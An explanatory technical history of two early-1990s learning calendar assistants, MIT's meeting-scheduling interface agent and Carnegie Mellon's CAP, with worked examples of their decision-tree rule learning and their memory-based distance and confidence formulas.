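# Learning apprentices for meeting scheduling at MIT and Carnegie Mellon

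## Two calendar assistants that learned by watching their users

In the early 1990s two American research groups built calendar programs that learned how a person schedules meetings by recording that person's scheduling. At the MIT Media Laboratory, Robyn Kozierok and Pattie Maes wrote an agent that predicted how its user would answer an invitation. At Carnegie Mellon University, Tom Mitchell and his colleagues wrote the Calendar Apprentice, or CAP, which suggested a meeting's length, place, day and start time while its user was entering it. Computer makers such as Apple and Hewlett-Packard had just released videos of software assistants that did office work the way their owners would have, but nobody yet knew how to build such an assistant.

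The hard part of automating meeting scheduling was that someone had to supply knowledge about the user. A program can easily find an empty hour in a calendar, but to find the hour a particular professor would pick, it would have to know that she keeps Friday mornings for writing, gives doctoral students an hour and undergraduates half an hour, and will move almost anything for the head of her department.

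### Why rules from users and programmers fell short

In *Learning Interface Agents*, a paper for the 1993 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Maes and Kozierok found the two usual ways of supplying them inadequate.

One approach was to leave the job to the user. Malone and Lai's Oval system, for example, let people write rules that sorted their incoming mail into folders. But users had to notice that a rule would help, take the trouble to write it in an abstract language, and change it whenever their work habits changed. Maes and Kozierok thought this was too much to expect of ordinary users, most of whom had no training in computing.

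The alternative was to have a programmer supply the knowledge. UCEgo, David Chin's help program for the Unix operating system, came with extensive knowledge of Unix and its users' goals. Writing all this down takes a huge amount of work, and little of it can be reused in the next application. The knowledge also doesn't adapt to different users or to changes in a user's habits. This last problem is probably the worst for a calendar, because one professor's scheduling habits aren't documented the way Unix is.

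Mitchell's group reached much the same view by considering cost. In *Personal learning apprentices*, Mitchell (1991) argued that many personal assistants were impractical only because building and maintaining their knowledge cost too much, and that a program that learned on the job might remove most of that cost. He used the term *learning apprentice* for an interactive program that acquires knowledge by recording how its user does a task in ordinary use. A secretary who has to schedule meetings anyway, for example, does not have to teach the program separately. Mitchell, Sridhar Mahadevan and Louis Steinberg had already described LEAP, a learning apprentice for circuit design, in 1985.

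Kozierok and Maes called their program a "learning interface agent" and modeled it on a personal secretary, but it fits the same definition. They added ways for the user to correct it and, in their later design, to train it on made-up cases. They also saw a benefit in its slow start. Ben Shneiderman, a researcher on human–computer interaction, had argued that people would feel they had lost control if an agent was highly skilled and autonomous from the first day. A program that starts with almost no knowledge and improves gives its user time to find out what it gets right before handing anything over. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the predictions keep improving, and they may get worse soon after the handover if the user's habits change.

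### The people and the dates

CAP was the first of the two to come into daily use. From June 1991, a secretary at Carnegie Mellon used it to manage a faculty member's calendar. Mitchell's 1991 paper reported that learned rules performed about as well as rules written by hand for the two meeting fields his group had tested by then. He planned to give copies to other users to see whether the program could adapt to different people. Lisa Dent, Jesús Boticario, John McDermott and David Zabowski worked with him on the early version. Mitchell, Rich Caruana, Dayne Freitag, McDermott and Zabowski published a fuller account, *Experience with a learning personal assistant*, in July 1994.

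MIT's first paper on its calendar assistant was *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992), written for a 1993 conference on intelligent user interfaces. Kozierok and Maes described the Carnegie Mellon project as similar to theirs. Maes also supervised Kozierok's master's thesis, *A learning approach to knowledge acquisition for intelligent interface agents* (1993). She later directed the Media Lab's Autonomous Agents group, whose work MIT News described for a general audience. Her survey article and the Carnegie Mellon account appeared in the same 1994 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, alongside a conversation with Marvin Minsky and a dozen other pieces on software agents.

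A working secretary used CAP from the start. The MIT agent was still a prototype in 1993. Kozierok and Maes had tried it on simulated users and were only beginning to test it on people in their own office.

### One meeting through each program

Suppose a graduate student wants to see her adviser next week.

At Carnegie Mellon, a student who wants to meet with her adviser asks the adviser's secretary, who tells CAP to add a meeting and types in the student's name. CAP already has facts about the student, such as her position, and a record of earlier meetings. As the secretary reaches each remaining field, CAP suggests a value: 60 minutes, the adviser's office, Tuesday, two o'clock. The secretary can accept the value or type a different one. If the student teaches on Tuesdays, the secretary enters Thursday instead, and CAP stores this *override* with the rest of the meeting. CAP derives if-then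 rules from the stored meetings and uses them to make later suggestions.

At MIT the student has her own copy of the calendar program. She picks Tuesday at two and names her adviser, and the program sends the invitation as a structured e-mail message to the adviser's calendar mailbox. The agent in the adviser's copy describes the situation in thirty-two details, which cover the meeting itself, any conflicting appointments, and how full the adviser's day and week already are. It then finds the most similar situations in its memory and checks how the adviser responded. The possible replies are to accept, to decline, to ask for another time, or to agree to attend part of the meeting. If the adviser has a committee meeting at two and has usually asked for another time in similar cases, the agent predicts that she will do so again and gives the prediction a numerical confidence rating.

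The agent then compares its confidence with two thresholds that the adviser has set. Below the "tell-me" threshold, a small cartoon face in the corner of the screen looks unsure, and the suggestion appears only if she asks for it. Above that threshold, a box shows the suggestion, and she can accept it or do something else. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, the agent sends the reply without asking and lists it in a report that she can read later. She can set the thresholds separately for each action, so that actions that are hard to undo require more confidence. She can also ask why the agent made a suggestion, and it shows her the earlier cases that it matched.

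A user might cancel a committee meeting and accept a meeting with a student when the agent had predicted otherwise. The agent then stores what she did and asks her whether it misjudged something, such as how much the student matters to her. If she says yes, it raises the student's rating a little.

CAP predicted the contents of a meeting that its user was creating, while the MIT agent predicted its user's reaction to a meeting that somebody else had proposed. One part of the MIT system resembled CAP more closely. A user setting up a group meeting could give a range of dates and have the agent find a time. The agent queried the other participants' agents for free slots and their users' probable responses to an invitation at each one, then combined the answers, giving more weight to people whom the others had rated as important. This procedure searched for a time that suited the group, whereas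 CAP guessed what one person would type.

### What counts as a correct prediction

Despite that difference, both programs kept the same sort of record. A *feature* is one recorded fact about a meeting or its circumstances, such as that the attendee is a graduate student or that the proposed hour has one conflict. The programmers chose the features in both projects. A *training example* is a recorded situation and the user's decision in it. "Graduate student, adviser's group, 60 minutes" is a training example for CAP's suggestions about length, and "invitation from a student, one conflict, asked for another time" is one for the MIT agent.

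The simplest way to score such a program is *exact-match accuracy*, the share of its suggestions that are identical to what the user chose. It gives no credit for near misses. If CAP suggests 2:00 p.m. and the secretary enters 2:30, the suggestion counts as wrong, just as 9:00 a.m. would.

A score of this kind is hard to interpret without knowing how well a program could do with little learning. Suppose that six in ten of the adviser's recent meetings lasted an hour. A program that always suggests an hour will be right about 60 percent of the time, without any information about students or weekdays. This is the *default baseline*, the accuracy reached by always suggesting the most common recent value. If learned rules get 65 percent, learning has added five percentage points. Replies to invitations have a baseline too. If someone accepts nearly everything, a program that always predicts "accept"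 will be right nearly every time.

This is the main reason nobody can compare CAP's results directly with the MIT agent's. A meeting can start at any of dozens of times, but an invitation allows only four replies, so getting half the suggestions right might be impressive for start times and poor for replies, depending on the baseline in each case. The comparison is harder still because an assistant can choose not to make a suggestion. If it makes suggestions only when its confidence is high, a larger share of them will tend to be correct, but its *coverage*, the share of cases in which it makes any suggestion, will be lower.

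CAP learned from the records of a secretary doing her job, with whatever illnesses, favors and last-minute changes the job involved. For the MIT experiment, Kozierok and Maes invented a group of eight people: a professor, her director and six students. They gave each person a timetable and a set of preferences, devised a series of meeting requests, and then chose each person's replies to fit the preferences. This was a fair test of whether an agent could find a pattern that the researchers had put there, and it let them run through months of meetings quickly. It is weaker evidence of how well the agents would work in an actual office. Maes and Kozierok predicted that the inconsistencies of real users would make the agents slower to reach good results.

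Later readers have had little more information for comparing the two. In *Interface agents*, a survey of the field, Middleton listed the two meeting schedulers one after the other, with accuracy results for CAP but none for the MIT agent. He noted that user trials of such programs followed no consistent method, which makes comparison difficult across the whole field.

### When learning pays

Maes and Kozierok thought that a program should learn from its user only if using it involves a lot of repetitive behavior and that behavior differs greatly from user to user.

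Learning is worthwhile when a person does the same thing again and again and her colleagues do something else. If an adviser sees each student at a different hour and in a different room, for reasons that never recur, the program can't use her past meetings to predict the next one, however many it has stored. If everybody in a department avoids the hour of the weekly seminar, a programmer can write that down once for all of them, and the knowledge-based approach will probably do better.

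Calendars look like a good fit, but there was little early evidence for the second condition, that users differ from one another. Mitchell wanted to hand out more copies because one secretary managing one calendar could show only that scheduling repeats itself. The MIT simulation cannot settle the matter either. Kozierok and Maes based most of their eight characters on actual people, then invented some of the preferences because several of those people had "very similar preferences" and the group was less diverse than they wanted. The sample was small and came from one kind of workplace, but it hints that people in an office may share more habits than the argument for a personal learner assumes.

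The condition about repetition also leaves out how long the repetition has to last. An adviser may hold her student meetings on Tuesday afternoons all fall, then move them to Thursdays when her spring timetable gives her a Tuesday class. The student, room and length of the meeting are the same as before, but the right day to suggest has changed. Such a change over time in the relation between a situation and what the user decides in it is called *drift*. The records of the Tuesday meetings were accurate when the program stored them, but they now lead it to suggest the wrong day. Kozierok and Maes expected this at a university, where schedules change often and preferences for particular times change with them, while a person's more general preferences are less likely to change. They intended to let the user tell the agent which parts of her recent behavior would be a poor guide to the future.

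## Learning scheduling rules from each day's meetings

CAP derived its if-then rules at night, after the secretary had finished entering the day's meetings, and based its suggestions the next morning partly on the new rules. It learned separate rules for each of the four fields it predicted.

### What CAP stored about each meeting

CAP took part of each training example from the fields the secretary filled in, such as the event type and the attendees' names. It also stored the state of the calendar program at that moment, and added each attendee's position and department and whether they belonged to the user's group. The user had to supply these facts about attendees when a name first appeared, and CAP reused them for every later meeting with that person.

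This was a small exception to the idea that a learning apprentice learns from ordinary work, but it was justified. Unlike a rule about a named person, a rule about graduate students works for a new student the secretary has never scheduled before.

In *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms*, Blum (1997) tried other learning methods on CAP's data and printed one record from Tom Mitchell's calendar. The record lists the twelve features CAP used to predict a meeting's location, followed by the room the user chose.

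| Feature | Value in this record |
|---|---|
| Type of event | meeting |
| Type of seminar | none |
| Attendees' sponsor | no value |
| Attendees' department | computer science |
| Attendees' position | faculty |
| Attendees in the user's group? | no |
| Name of course | none |
| Speakers' department | no value |
| Name of group | no value |
| At lunchtime? | no |
| Single attendee? | yes |
| Number of attendees | 1 |
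| **Location chosen** | **room dh4301c** |

Five of the twelve entries on the list are blank because an ordinary meeting with one colleague has no speaker, seminar or course. The list also leaves out the colleague's name. CAP stored names, but it predicted this room from the kind of person the colleague was.

One field could also help predict another. For example, the features for predicting the start time included the day of the week, so CAP could learn that a group met at ten on Mondays and at three on Thursdays. It couldn't use the day to predict the day itself, which is one reason each field needed its own list of features.

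Nobody could list all the possible values in advance, because new seminars started and meetings moved to rooms that the secretary had never typed into CAP. The program could suggest a room only after she had typed it once.

### The nightly procedure

Each night CAP went through the same steps:

1. Compare the day's meetings with every rule already on the list, and update the rule's record of how often it applied and how often it gave the value the user chose.
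2. Take the 180 most recent meetings. Draw 120 of them at random for training and keep the other 60 for testing.
3. Grow a decision tree from the training meetings for each of the four fields.
4. Turn every path through a tree into an if-then rule.
5. Remove the conditions that don't help from each rule.
6. Merge the new rules into the old list and sort the list by success rate.

The designers chose a *training window* of 180 examples by trying different numbers, according to Blum. Mitchell's calendar yielded 1,685 examples in two years, or about sixteen a week, so the window covered roughly eleven weeks of his meetings, which matters when habits change with the semester.

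At that rate, only three or so of the 180 meetings would be new on a typical night. Each night's trees therefore come from almost the same meetings as the previous night's, but they can still turn out differently because CAP draws a new random sample of 120. An unlucky draw may produce a poor rule, but that rule is ranked against those from other nights and moves down the list as its failures accumulate.

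CAP tests rules on 60 separate meetings because a tree can fit its training examples too closely. With enough features, it can separate nearly all 120 training meetings from one another and get each one right without finding any habit that will recur. Meetings that weren't used to grow the tree give a fairer idea of how well a rule will predict future meetings. But with only 60 of them, a rule that applies to one meeting in twenty will come up about three times, and being right all three times is weak evidence. The record that CAP updates every night (step 1) gradually makes up for the small test set.

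CAP updated its rules at night because its learning methods were slow. If the secretary overrode a suggestion in the morning, CAP could repeat the mistake for the rest of the day. Blum estimated the effect of this delay by limiting his own, faster program to overnight updates. Its average accuracy fell by three or four percentage points on Mitchell's calendar and by more on a second user's.

### Growing a decision tree

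A decision tree is a set of tests in which the result of one determines which comes next. A tree for meeting durations might first test whether a meeting has a single attendee and, if so, test that person's position. Each path ends in a *leaf*, which gives a duration.

CAP grew its trees with ID3, a method that Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, described in detail. ID3 has to decide which feature to test first. The best feature would divide the meetings into groups that each have a single duration, and a useless one would leave every group as mixed as the whole. To compare the features, ID3 needs a measure of how mixed a group is, and it uses *entropy*. For a set of meetings $S$ in which a share $p_i$ has the $i$-th value of the field to be predicted, the entropy is

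$$H(S) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when all the meetings have the same duration and 1 when half last thirty minutes and half last sixty. Quinlan gave the formula for two outcomes. The sum has more terms for a field like location, which has many possible rooms.

The *information gain* of a feature $A$ is the amount by which splitting on it reduces the entropy:

$$\text{Gain}(S, A) = H(S) - \sum_v \frac{|S_v|}{|S|} H(S_v)$$

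Here $S_v$ is the group of meetings for which the feature has the value $v$. The sum is the average entropy of the groups, weighted by their size.

Suppose that CAP has only ten meetings to learn from.

| Attendees | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 5 | 0 |
| One faculty member | 0 | 1 |
| Several students | 0 | 3 |
| Several faculty members | 0 | 1 |

Five meetings are short and five are long, so the entropy at the start is 1 bit. Splitting on "single attendee?" puts six meetings in one group, of which five are short and one is long. The entropy of this group is

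$$-\tfrac{5}{6}\log_2\tfrac{5}{6} - \tfrac{1}{6}\log_2\tfrac{1}{6} \approx 0.65$$

The other four meetings are all long, so their entropy is 0. The gain is therefore

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{6}{10}\times 0.65 + \tfrac{4}{10}\times 0\right) \approx 0.61 \text{ bits}$$

Splitting on the attendees' position does worse. It puts eight meetings with students in one group (five short, three long) and two meetings with faculty in the other (both long), for a gain of about 0.24 bits. ID3 therefore tests "single attendee?" first.

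ID3 then repeats the process on each group. The four meetings with several attendees need no further test, so they become a leaf that gives sixty minutes. Among the other six, position perfectly separates the five students from the one faculty member, so ID3 tests position next, which completes the tree.

ID3 never reconsiders an earlier choice. Quinlan wrote that it generally finds simple trees but can't guarantee that there isn't a better one. There are far too many trees that fit the examples to generate them all and pick the simplest.

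Unlike these ten meetings, two real meetings may have identical values for every recorded feature but different lengths, so no tree can tell them apart. At such a leaf, it makes sense to predict the most common value. A tree may also have a branch that none of its training meetings reached, perhaps because the 120 included no visit from a funder. The original ID3 made no prediction there. Quinlan thought it better to use the most common value among the meetings at the node above, and anyone rebuilding CAP would probably want to do the same.

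A more serious problem is that information gain favors features with many values. If each of the ten meetings had a different list of attendees, splitting on the names would produce ten groups of one meeting each, all with zero entropy. The gain would be one bit, the highest possible, but the tree would be useless for anybody who wasn't on one of those lists.

Quinlan's remedy was the *gain ratio*. It divides a feature's gain by the entropy of the feature's own values, which is large for a feature that splits the meetings into many small groups. Ten different lists of names have an entropy of $\log_2 10$, or about 3.32 bits, so the ratio for names is about 0.30. "Single attendee?" divides the meetings six to four, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits and a ratio of about 0.63, so it wins after all. (Quinlan applied the ratio only to features whose gain is at least average, since otherwise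 a nearly useless feature could win by having a very small denominator.)

He also found that the gain ratio predicted best when a feature with many values had a coarser companion that carried the same information in less detail. CAP's location record includes both the number of attendees and "Single attendee?", which a tree can use to separate private meetings from group meetings without creating a branch for each number of attendees. With only 120 training meetings, many such branches would leave too few meetings in each to learn from.

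### Turning paths into rules

The tree for the ten meetings has three leaves, so it yields three rules:

- If there are several attendees, then 60 minutes.
- If there is one attendee and the position is student, then 30 minutes.
- If there is one attendee and the position is faculty, then 60 minutes.

CAP next looked for conditions it could drop. Without "one attendee", the rule about faculty becomes "if the position is faculty, then 60 minutes". This shorter rule covers two of the ten meetings and is correct for both, whereas the longer version covered only one, so the condition can be dropped.

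The rule about students needs both conditions. Dropping "one attendee" would make it apply to all eight meetings with students, of which it would get only five right, and dropping "student" would make it apply to all six private meetings, including one with a faculty member that it would get wrong.

Dropping conditions makes the rules more general and easier to read. It also removes tests that made sense only as part of the tree. ID3 tested the number of attendees first because that helped classify the meetings as a whole, so every path included that test, even where it didn't matter.

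Most of the rules that CAP ended up with were quite short, according to Blum, who took this as a reason to try a program whose rules all had exactly two conditions. Several of the rules that it trusted most concerned the length of Mitchell's meetings:

- A meeting with one person from the ECE department takes 30 minutes.
- A meeting with more than one person, all of them research programmers, takes 60 minutes.
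- A meeting with faculty members from outside Carnegie Mellon takes 60 minutes.

The learned rules are ones a new secretary might pick up in the first few months. Nobody would have thought to ask Mitchell how long his meetings with research programmers last, and he might not have known.

### From a list of rules to a suggestion

Each meeting follows exactly one path through a tree, but it can match more than one of the shortened rules. For example, a meeting with several faculty members matches both the rule about several attendees and the rule about faculty. These two rules agree, but others won't, especially once the list has rules from many nights.

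To settle such conflicts, CAP went down its list of rules, which was sorted from highest success rate to lowest. It took its suggestion from the first rule whose conditions all matched the new meeting.

Suppose one rule gives 30 minutes for meetings with students and has been right in 30 cases out of 40, while another gives 60 minutes for students the user supervises and has been right in 18 out of 20. A supervised student matches both rules, and CAP suggests 60 minutes because the second rule has the higher success rate (90 percent against 75). If the second rule had been right only 12 times out of 20, CAP would have used the first and suggested 30 minutes, even though the second is more specific.

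Sorting rules by success rate can rank new rules too high. A rule that has been right both times it applied has a perfect record, so a simple sort would put it above one that has been right 45 times out of 50. One standard correction adds one success and one failure to every record before computing the rate. The new rule then scores 3 out of 4, or 75 percent, and the established one scores 46 out of 52, or 88 percent. A new rule can still reach the top, but it has to be right more times first.

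Merging old and new rules also let CAP keep those learned from meetings that had since dropped out of its 180-meeting window, as long as newer rules did not displace them. The nightly update of each rule's record was the only check on whether these older rules were still accurate.

The rules for day and time don't give the date, which the secretary has to enter. CAP learned days of the week instead because dates never recur, so a rule about March 14 would be useless the following month. If a rule gives Tuesday, the simplest conversion is to take the next Tuesday on the calendar.

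A rule that suggests two o'clock for meetings with students will suggest it even if the faculty member has a committee meeting then. The calendar program can detect the conflict and either go down the list to the next matching rule that gives a free time or try the same hour a week later. Going down the list assumes that she would rather see the student soon, while waiting a week assumes that she cares more about keeping to her usual hour.

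### Choosing the features automatically

CAP recorded many more features than it used for any one prediction. Blum assembled a set of 34, even after leaving out those that his programs couldn't represent well and those that weren't legitimate for all four fields. CAP's tree-growing program got only 16 to predict the day, 15 for the start time, 12 for the location and 11 for the length.

Withholding some features from the program may help, even though it is supposed to find out for itself which ones matter, because irrelevant features sometimes fit the data by chance. A branch of a tree might have six meetings left in it, three short and three long. A yes-or-no feature with values as random as coin tosses would separate the short meetings from the long ones perfectly one time in 32. With 34 such features, the chance that at least one does so is about two in three. ID3 would then choose that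 feature, since its gain is the highest possible, and the resulting rule would be meaningless. With 12 features, the chance falls to about one in three.

Caruana and Freitag, who both worked on CAP, examined this problem in *Greedy attribute selection* (1994), using two prediction tasks from the calendar data. They found that ID3 and its successor C4.5 did poorly on new meetings when given all the available features. Choosing the features by hand would have required the programmer whom a learning apprentice was supposed to replace, so Caruana and Freitag looked for a way to automate the choice.

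Testing every combination of features was infeasible. There are about 17 billion possible sets of 34 features, and testing a set means growing a tree from it and measuring how well the tree predicts meetings that weren't used to grow it. A *greedy* search tests far fewer sets. It can start with no features, test each one alone and keep the best, then test each of the others in combination with that one, and so on until no addition helps. This takes at most 595 trees for 34 features. A greedy search can also start with all the features and repeatedly remove the one whose removal most improves the tree's predictions.

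Caruana and Freitag compared five greedy search procedures, and their experiments suggested that such searches could substantially improve predictions on new meetings. They also devised a way to reduce computation by storing earlier results. This can save a lot of work because a tree usually tests only some of the available features, and removing one it never tested does not change the tree.

A greedy search that adds one feature at a time can miss two features that are valuable only together. Caruana and Freitag also tried two existing methods, FOCUS and RELIEF, on the same tasks. These methods judge the features directly from the examples, without growing a tree for each set. The advantage of growing the trees is that it measures how well ID3 will predict with a particular set, which is what the designers cared about.

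When Blum gave his programs the larger set of 34 features, their accuracy often went up, because some features that hadn't been useful to ID3 were useful to them. So a feature missing from CAP's selected list for durations may still have mattered to the person who decided how long the meeting should be.

### Why decision trees and not a neural network

The designers also tried a neural network, which stores what it has learned as numerical weights on the connections between many simple units, and several other kinds of decision tree. None performed better than the method they chose, so they were able to decide on other grounds. The comparison is weak evidence about neural networks in general, because CAP had only a few months of one person's meetings to learn from at a time.

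One advantage of rules over a neural network is that people can read them. If CAP keeps suggesting an hour for meetings with research programmers, its user can find the rule responsible and decide whether she agrees with it. In a network, she would find only a long list of weights, none of which is about research programmers in particular.

Rules are also separate from one another, so CAP could drop a bad one without changing the rest. The nightly procedure depends on this separation, which let CAP combine new rules with older ones, keep a separate record for each, and rank the poor ones lower. Each weight in a neural network contributes to many predictions, so there is no obvious way to remove what the network learned about one seminar, or to merge the better parts of an old network and a new one.

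Quinlan was more doubtful that learned trees are readable. He wrote that experts often found little that was familiar in trees for their own field, and he suspected that this was partly because a tree doesn't divide naturally into separate pieces. CAP avoided the worst of this problem by cutting its trees into short rules. But even a short rule can mislead someone who reads it alone, because it applies only when no rule above it matches. The rule that gives faculty members an hour may look sensible even if it hasn't influenced any suggestion for weeks.

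## Predicting replies to invitations from remembered cases

The MIT agent stored its training examples rather than a ranked set of rules. When an invitation arrived, it looked for the examples most similar to the invitation. This is *memory-based learning*, in which a program stores past cases and generalizes only when it has to make a prediction. Stanfill and Waltz described the technique in 1986 and tried it on the pronunciation of vowels.

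Each case recorded the action the user took and described the situation using the thirty-two features Kozierok and Maes had chosen. The agent could not learn habits that depended on other features.

The agent computed the distance between a new invitation and every case in memory, then picked the five closest cases. Each counted toward the reply the user had given in that case, and the agent predicted the reply with the highest total. Most of the difficulty in this method is in defining the distance between an invitation and a case.

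### Measuring how alike two invitations are

The agent used the user's past replies to measure how similar two invitations were. It counted two values of a feature, such as the hour, as similar if the user had responded to them in similar ways. Two invitations from the same student about the same topic, differing only in the hour, could therefore count as similar for one user but not for another.

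Suppose an adviser has answered thirty invitations, ten for each of three parts of the day.

| Time proposed | Accepted | Asked for another time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 a.m. | 2 | 8 |
| 10 a.m. to noon | 9 | 1 |
| After 4 p.m. | 3 | 7 |

The adviser tries to avoid meetings in both the early morning and the late afternoon. The agent would go by her replies, so it would treat the early morning as much more like the late afternoon than the late morning, even though the early and late morning are next to each other on the clock.

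Kozierok and Maes explained this comparison in words and referred to Stanfill and Waltz, whose formula appears in a later survey by Wettschereck, Aha and Mohri, in *A Review and Empirical Evaluation of Feature Weighting Methods*. The difference between two values $u$ and $v$ of a feature $f$ is

$$\delta_f(u,v) = \sum_a \big(P(a \mid f=u) - P(a \mid f=v)\big)^2$$

Here $P(a \mid f=u)$ is the share of remembered cases with $f=u$ in which the user took action $a$. The difference between early morning and late afternoon is $(0.2-0.3)^2 + (0.8-0.7)^2 = 0.02$. The difference between early and late morning is $(0.2-0.9)^2 + (0.8-0.1)^2 = 0.98$.

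Some features also matter more than others, so the agent gave each one a weight. The weight depended on the feature's value in the new invitation. A direct conflict with a lecture might settle the adviser's reply almost every time, while an hour with no conflict leaves it open, so the number of conflicts should count for more in the first situation. In the Stanfill–Waltz formula, the weight is

$$w_f(u) = \sqrt{\sum_a P(a \mid f=u)^2}$$

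The weight equals 1 if the user has always replied in the same way to invitations with the value $u$, and 0.5 if she has chosen each of four replies equally often. The weight of the time of day is $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.91$ for an invitation between ten and noon. It is about 0.76 for one after four, because her replies to those invitations were less consistent.

The distance between a new invitation $x$ and a remembered case $s$ is the weighted sum over all the features:

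$$d(x,s) = \sum_{f} w_f(x_f)\,\delta_f(x_f, s_f)$$

If the new invitation is for eleven o'clock and the remembered one was for half past four, the time of day adds $0.91 \times 0.72$, or about 0.65, to the distance. The other thirty-one features add their own amounts.

The MIT agent may not have used exactly this formula for the weights. Maes and Kozierok printed some possible weights for the calendar agent, ranging from 0.05 to 0.65. The formula can't give a weight as low as 0.05 when there are only a few possible actions, so either the agent computed its weights differently or the numbers were illustrative.

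The weights also may not have helped much. Wettschereck and colleagues found surprisingly little evidence that they improve predictions made with this kind of distance, and their own experiments with a close variant showed little difference. They also cited tests by Aha in which counting the features on which two cases differed worked better for some tasks. Kozierok and Maes didn't report results for an agent without weights, so it's hard to say whether invitations were an exception.

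Numerical features caused a different problem, because the comparison needs several cases with each value, but the number of hours already booked for meetings might be different almost every week. Kozierok and Maes therefore divided such numbers into ranges by hand. The drawback, according to Wilson and Martinez in *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions*, is that two values in the same range count as equal even if they are at opposite ends of it. With a range from five to ten hours, the agent would treat a week with five hours of meetings the same as a week with ten. In tests on 48 applications, Wilson and Martinez got better average accuracy on data that mixed numbers and categories with distances that used the exact numbers.

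A value that has never occurred before causes a worse problem, because the shares in the formula become zero divided by zero. Wilson and Martinez set them to zero by convention, but this doesn't solve the problem. An assistant that treated every colleague's name as a separate value would have this problem whenever someone new sent an invitation.

Finally, the distance measure counts each feature separately, although some matter only in combination. Several of the thirty-two features described the conflicting meeting and are irrelevant when there is no conflict. A decision tree can test for a conflict first and use those features only if there is one. Kozierok and Maes hoped to get a similar effect by having the program construct combined features automatically, but they left this for later.

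### From five cases to a prediction

The closer a remembered case was to the new invitation, the more it counted. The score of an action $a$ was

$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_{s \in S_a} \frac{1}{d_s}$$

where $S_a$ contains those of the five closest cases in which the user took that action, and $d_s$ is the distance to case $s$.

Suppose the adviser accepted in four of the five cases, at distances 2, 3, 4 and 5, and declined in the other, at distance 6. Accepting scores $\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15 \approx 1.28$ and declining scores $\tfrac16 \approx 0.17$, so the agent predicts that she will accept. But one very similar case can outweigh several less similar ones. If the declined invitation were at distance 0.5, declining would score 2, and the agent would predict "decline" even though she had accepted the other four invitations.

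The formula fails if a remembered case matches the new invitation exactly, because its distance is then zero. Adding a small constant to every distance would fix this.

The agent also computed its confidence in the prediction. On the reading that best fits the definitions published with it, the formula was

$$\text{confidence} = \left(1 - \frac{d_{\text{pred}}/n_{\text{pred}}}{d_{\text{other}}/n_{\text{other}}}\right) \times \frac{n_{\text{total}}}{m}$$

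The terms have these meanings:

- $d_{\text{pred}}$ is the distance to the closest case with the predicted action, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to the closest case with a different one.
- $n_{\text{pred}}$ and $n_{\text{other}}$ are the numbers of cases with the predicted action and with other actions. They include only cases that are among the closest $m$ and nearer than a fixed cutoff, which was 12.0 in the MIT experiment.
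- $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of the closest $m$ cases that are nearer than the cutoff.
- $m$ is the number of cases consulted, here five.

In the example, $d_{\text{pred}} = 2$, $n_{\text{pred}} = 4$, $d_{\text{other}} = 6$ and $n_{\text{other}} = 1$, and all five cases are within the cutoff. The confidence is therefore

$$\left(1 - \frac{2/4}{6/1}\right) \times \frac55 \approx 0.92$$

The fraction in the parentheses gets smaller when the cases that support the prediction are closer and more numerous than those against it. The last factor reduces the confidence when little in memory resembles the new invitation. If only two of the five cases were within the cutoff, this factor would be 0.4, however well those two agreed. It matters most in the first weeks, when even the five closest cases may not be similar to the new invitation.

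Both papers probably make two mistakes in their definitions. They define $n_{\text{other}}$ as the "minimum of 1 or the number" of nearby cases with other actions. Read literally, this could never be more than 1, and it would be 0 whenever all the nearby cases agreed, which would put a zero in a denominator. Taking the larger of the two numbers makes sense, since it keeps $n_{\text{other}}$ from falling below 1. But then $n_{\text{total}}$ has to be a plain count of the nearby cases. The papers also describe it as $n_{\text{pred}} + n_{\text{other}}$, which would give six for five cases that all agree.

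The other probable mistake is in the condition for zero confidence. The agent replaced any negative result with zero, and both papers give the condition as $d_{\text{pred}}/n_{\text{pred}} < d_{\text{other}}/n_{\text{other}}$. In the example, 0.5 is less than 6, so the agent would have no confidence in a fairly clear case. The inequality should almost certainly point the other way. Confidence would correctly be zero if the adviser had accepted one invitation at distance 1 and declined four at distances 2, 7, 7 and 7. Accepting has a slightly higher score (1 against 0.93), but the confidence formula gives $1 - \frac{1/1}{2/4} = -1$, so the agent reports zero.

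A later example supports this reading of both formulas. *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*, by Fleming and Cohen, draws on Kozierok's master's thesis to work through a prediction by MIT's e-mail agent, which used the same method. The user files messages from David Fleming in one folder and messages about a hockey pool in another, and the agent must predict where a message from David Fleming about the hockey pool will go. The two closest cases, at distances of 0.8714 and 0.8892, favor the David folder. The next two, at 0.9086 and 0.9090, favor the hockey folder. Adding the inverse distances for each folder gives 2.272 for David and 2.201 for hockey, exactly the scores that Fleming and Cohen reported. The confidence comes to about 0.04, which agrees with their remark that it would be very low.

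In such a case the MIT agent would probably do nothing, and the user would have to notice that the message was still there. Fleming and Cohen thought an agent should instead ask the user when the two best scores are close, say within 10 percent of each other. A calendar assistant would face the same choice when the head of the department proposed a meeting at an hour the adviser usually avoids.

The formula doesn't tie confidence to how often such predictions succeed, so a confidence of 0.92 doesn't mean a 92 percent chance of being right. To choose her two thresholds, one for suggesting and one for acting, a user had to learn from experience how often predictions at a given confidence were right.

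### Correcting the importance of people and topics

The agent learned by storing the user's replies and by adjusting its ratings of how important each colleague and each keyword in the meeting descriptions was to her. All the ratings started at a neutral value, and she could change them by hand.

These ratings affected predictions through features such as the importance of the invitation's sender. Invitations from two people with similar ratings could therefore count as alike, even if the user had rarely met with one of them. CAP got a similar benefit from recording attendees' positions, but its users entered those as facts, whereas importance is a matter of opinion that the user may never have put a number on.

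When the user blamed a wrong prediction on the rating of a person or topic, the agent changed that rating by a small constant multiplied by a number that depended on how far her action differed from the predicted one. Kozierok and Maes ordered the actions from most positive to most negative:

1. Cancel or move a conflicting meeting in order to attend.
2. Accept.
3. Ask for another time.
4. Decline.

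The researchers didn't publish the numbers, but suppose the four actions count as +2, +1, −1 and −2 and the constant is 3. The agent predicts that the adviser will decline a student's invitation. She accepts and says the student's rating was too low, so it rises by $3 \times (1-(-2)) = 9$ points. If she had moved a committee meeting to see him, it would have risen by 12. If she had declined an invitation that the agent predicted she would accept, and said the topic's rating was too high, that rating would have dropped by 9.

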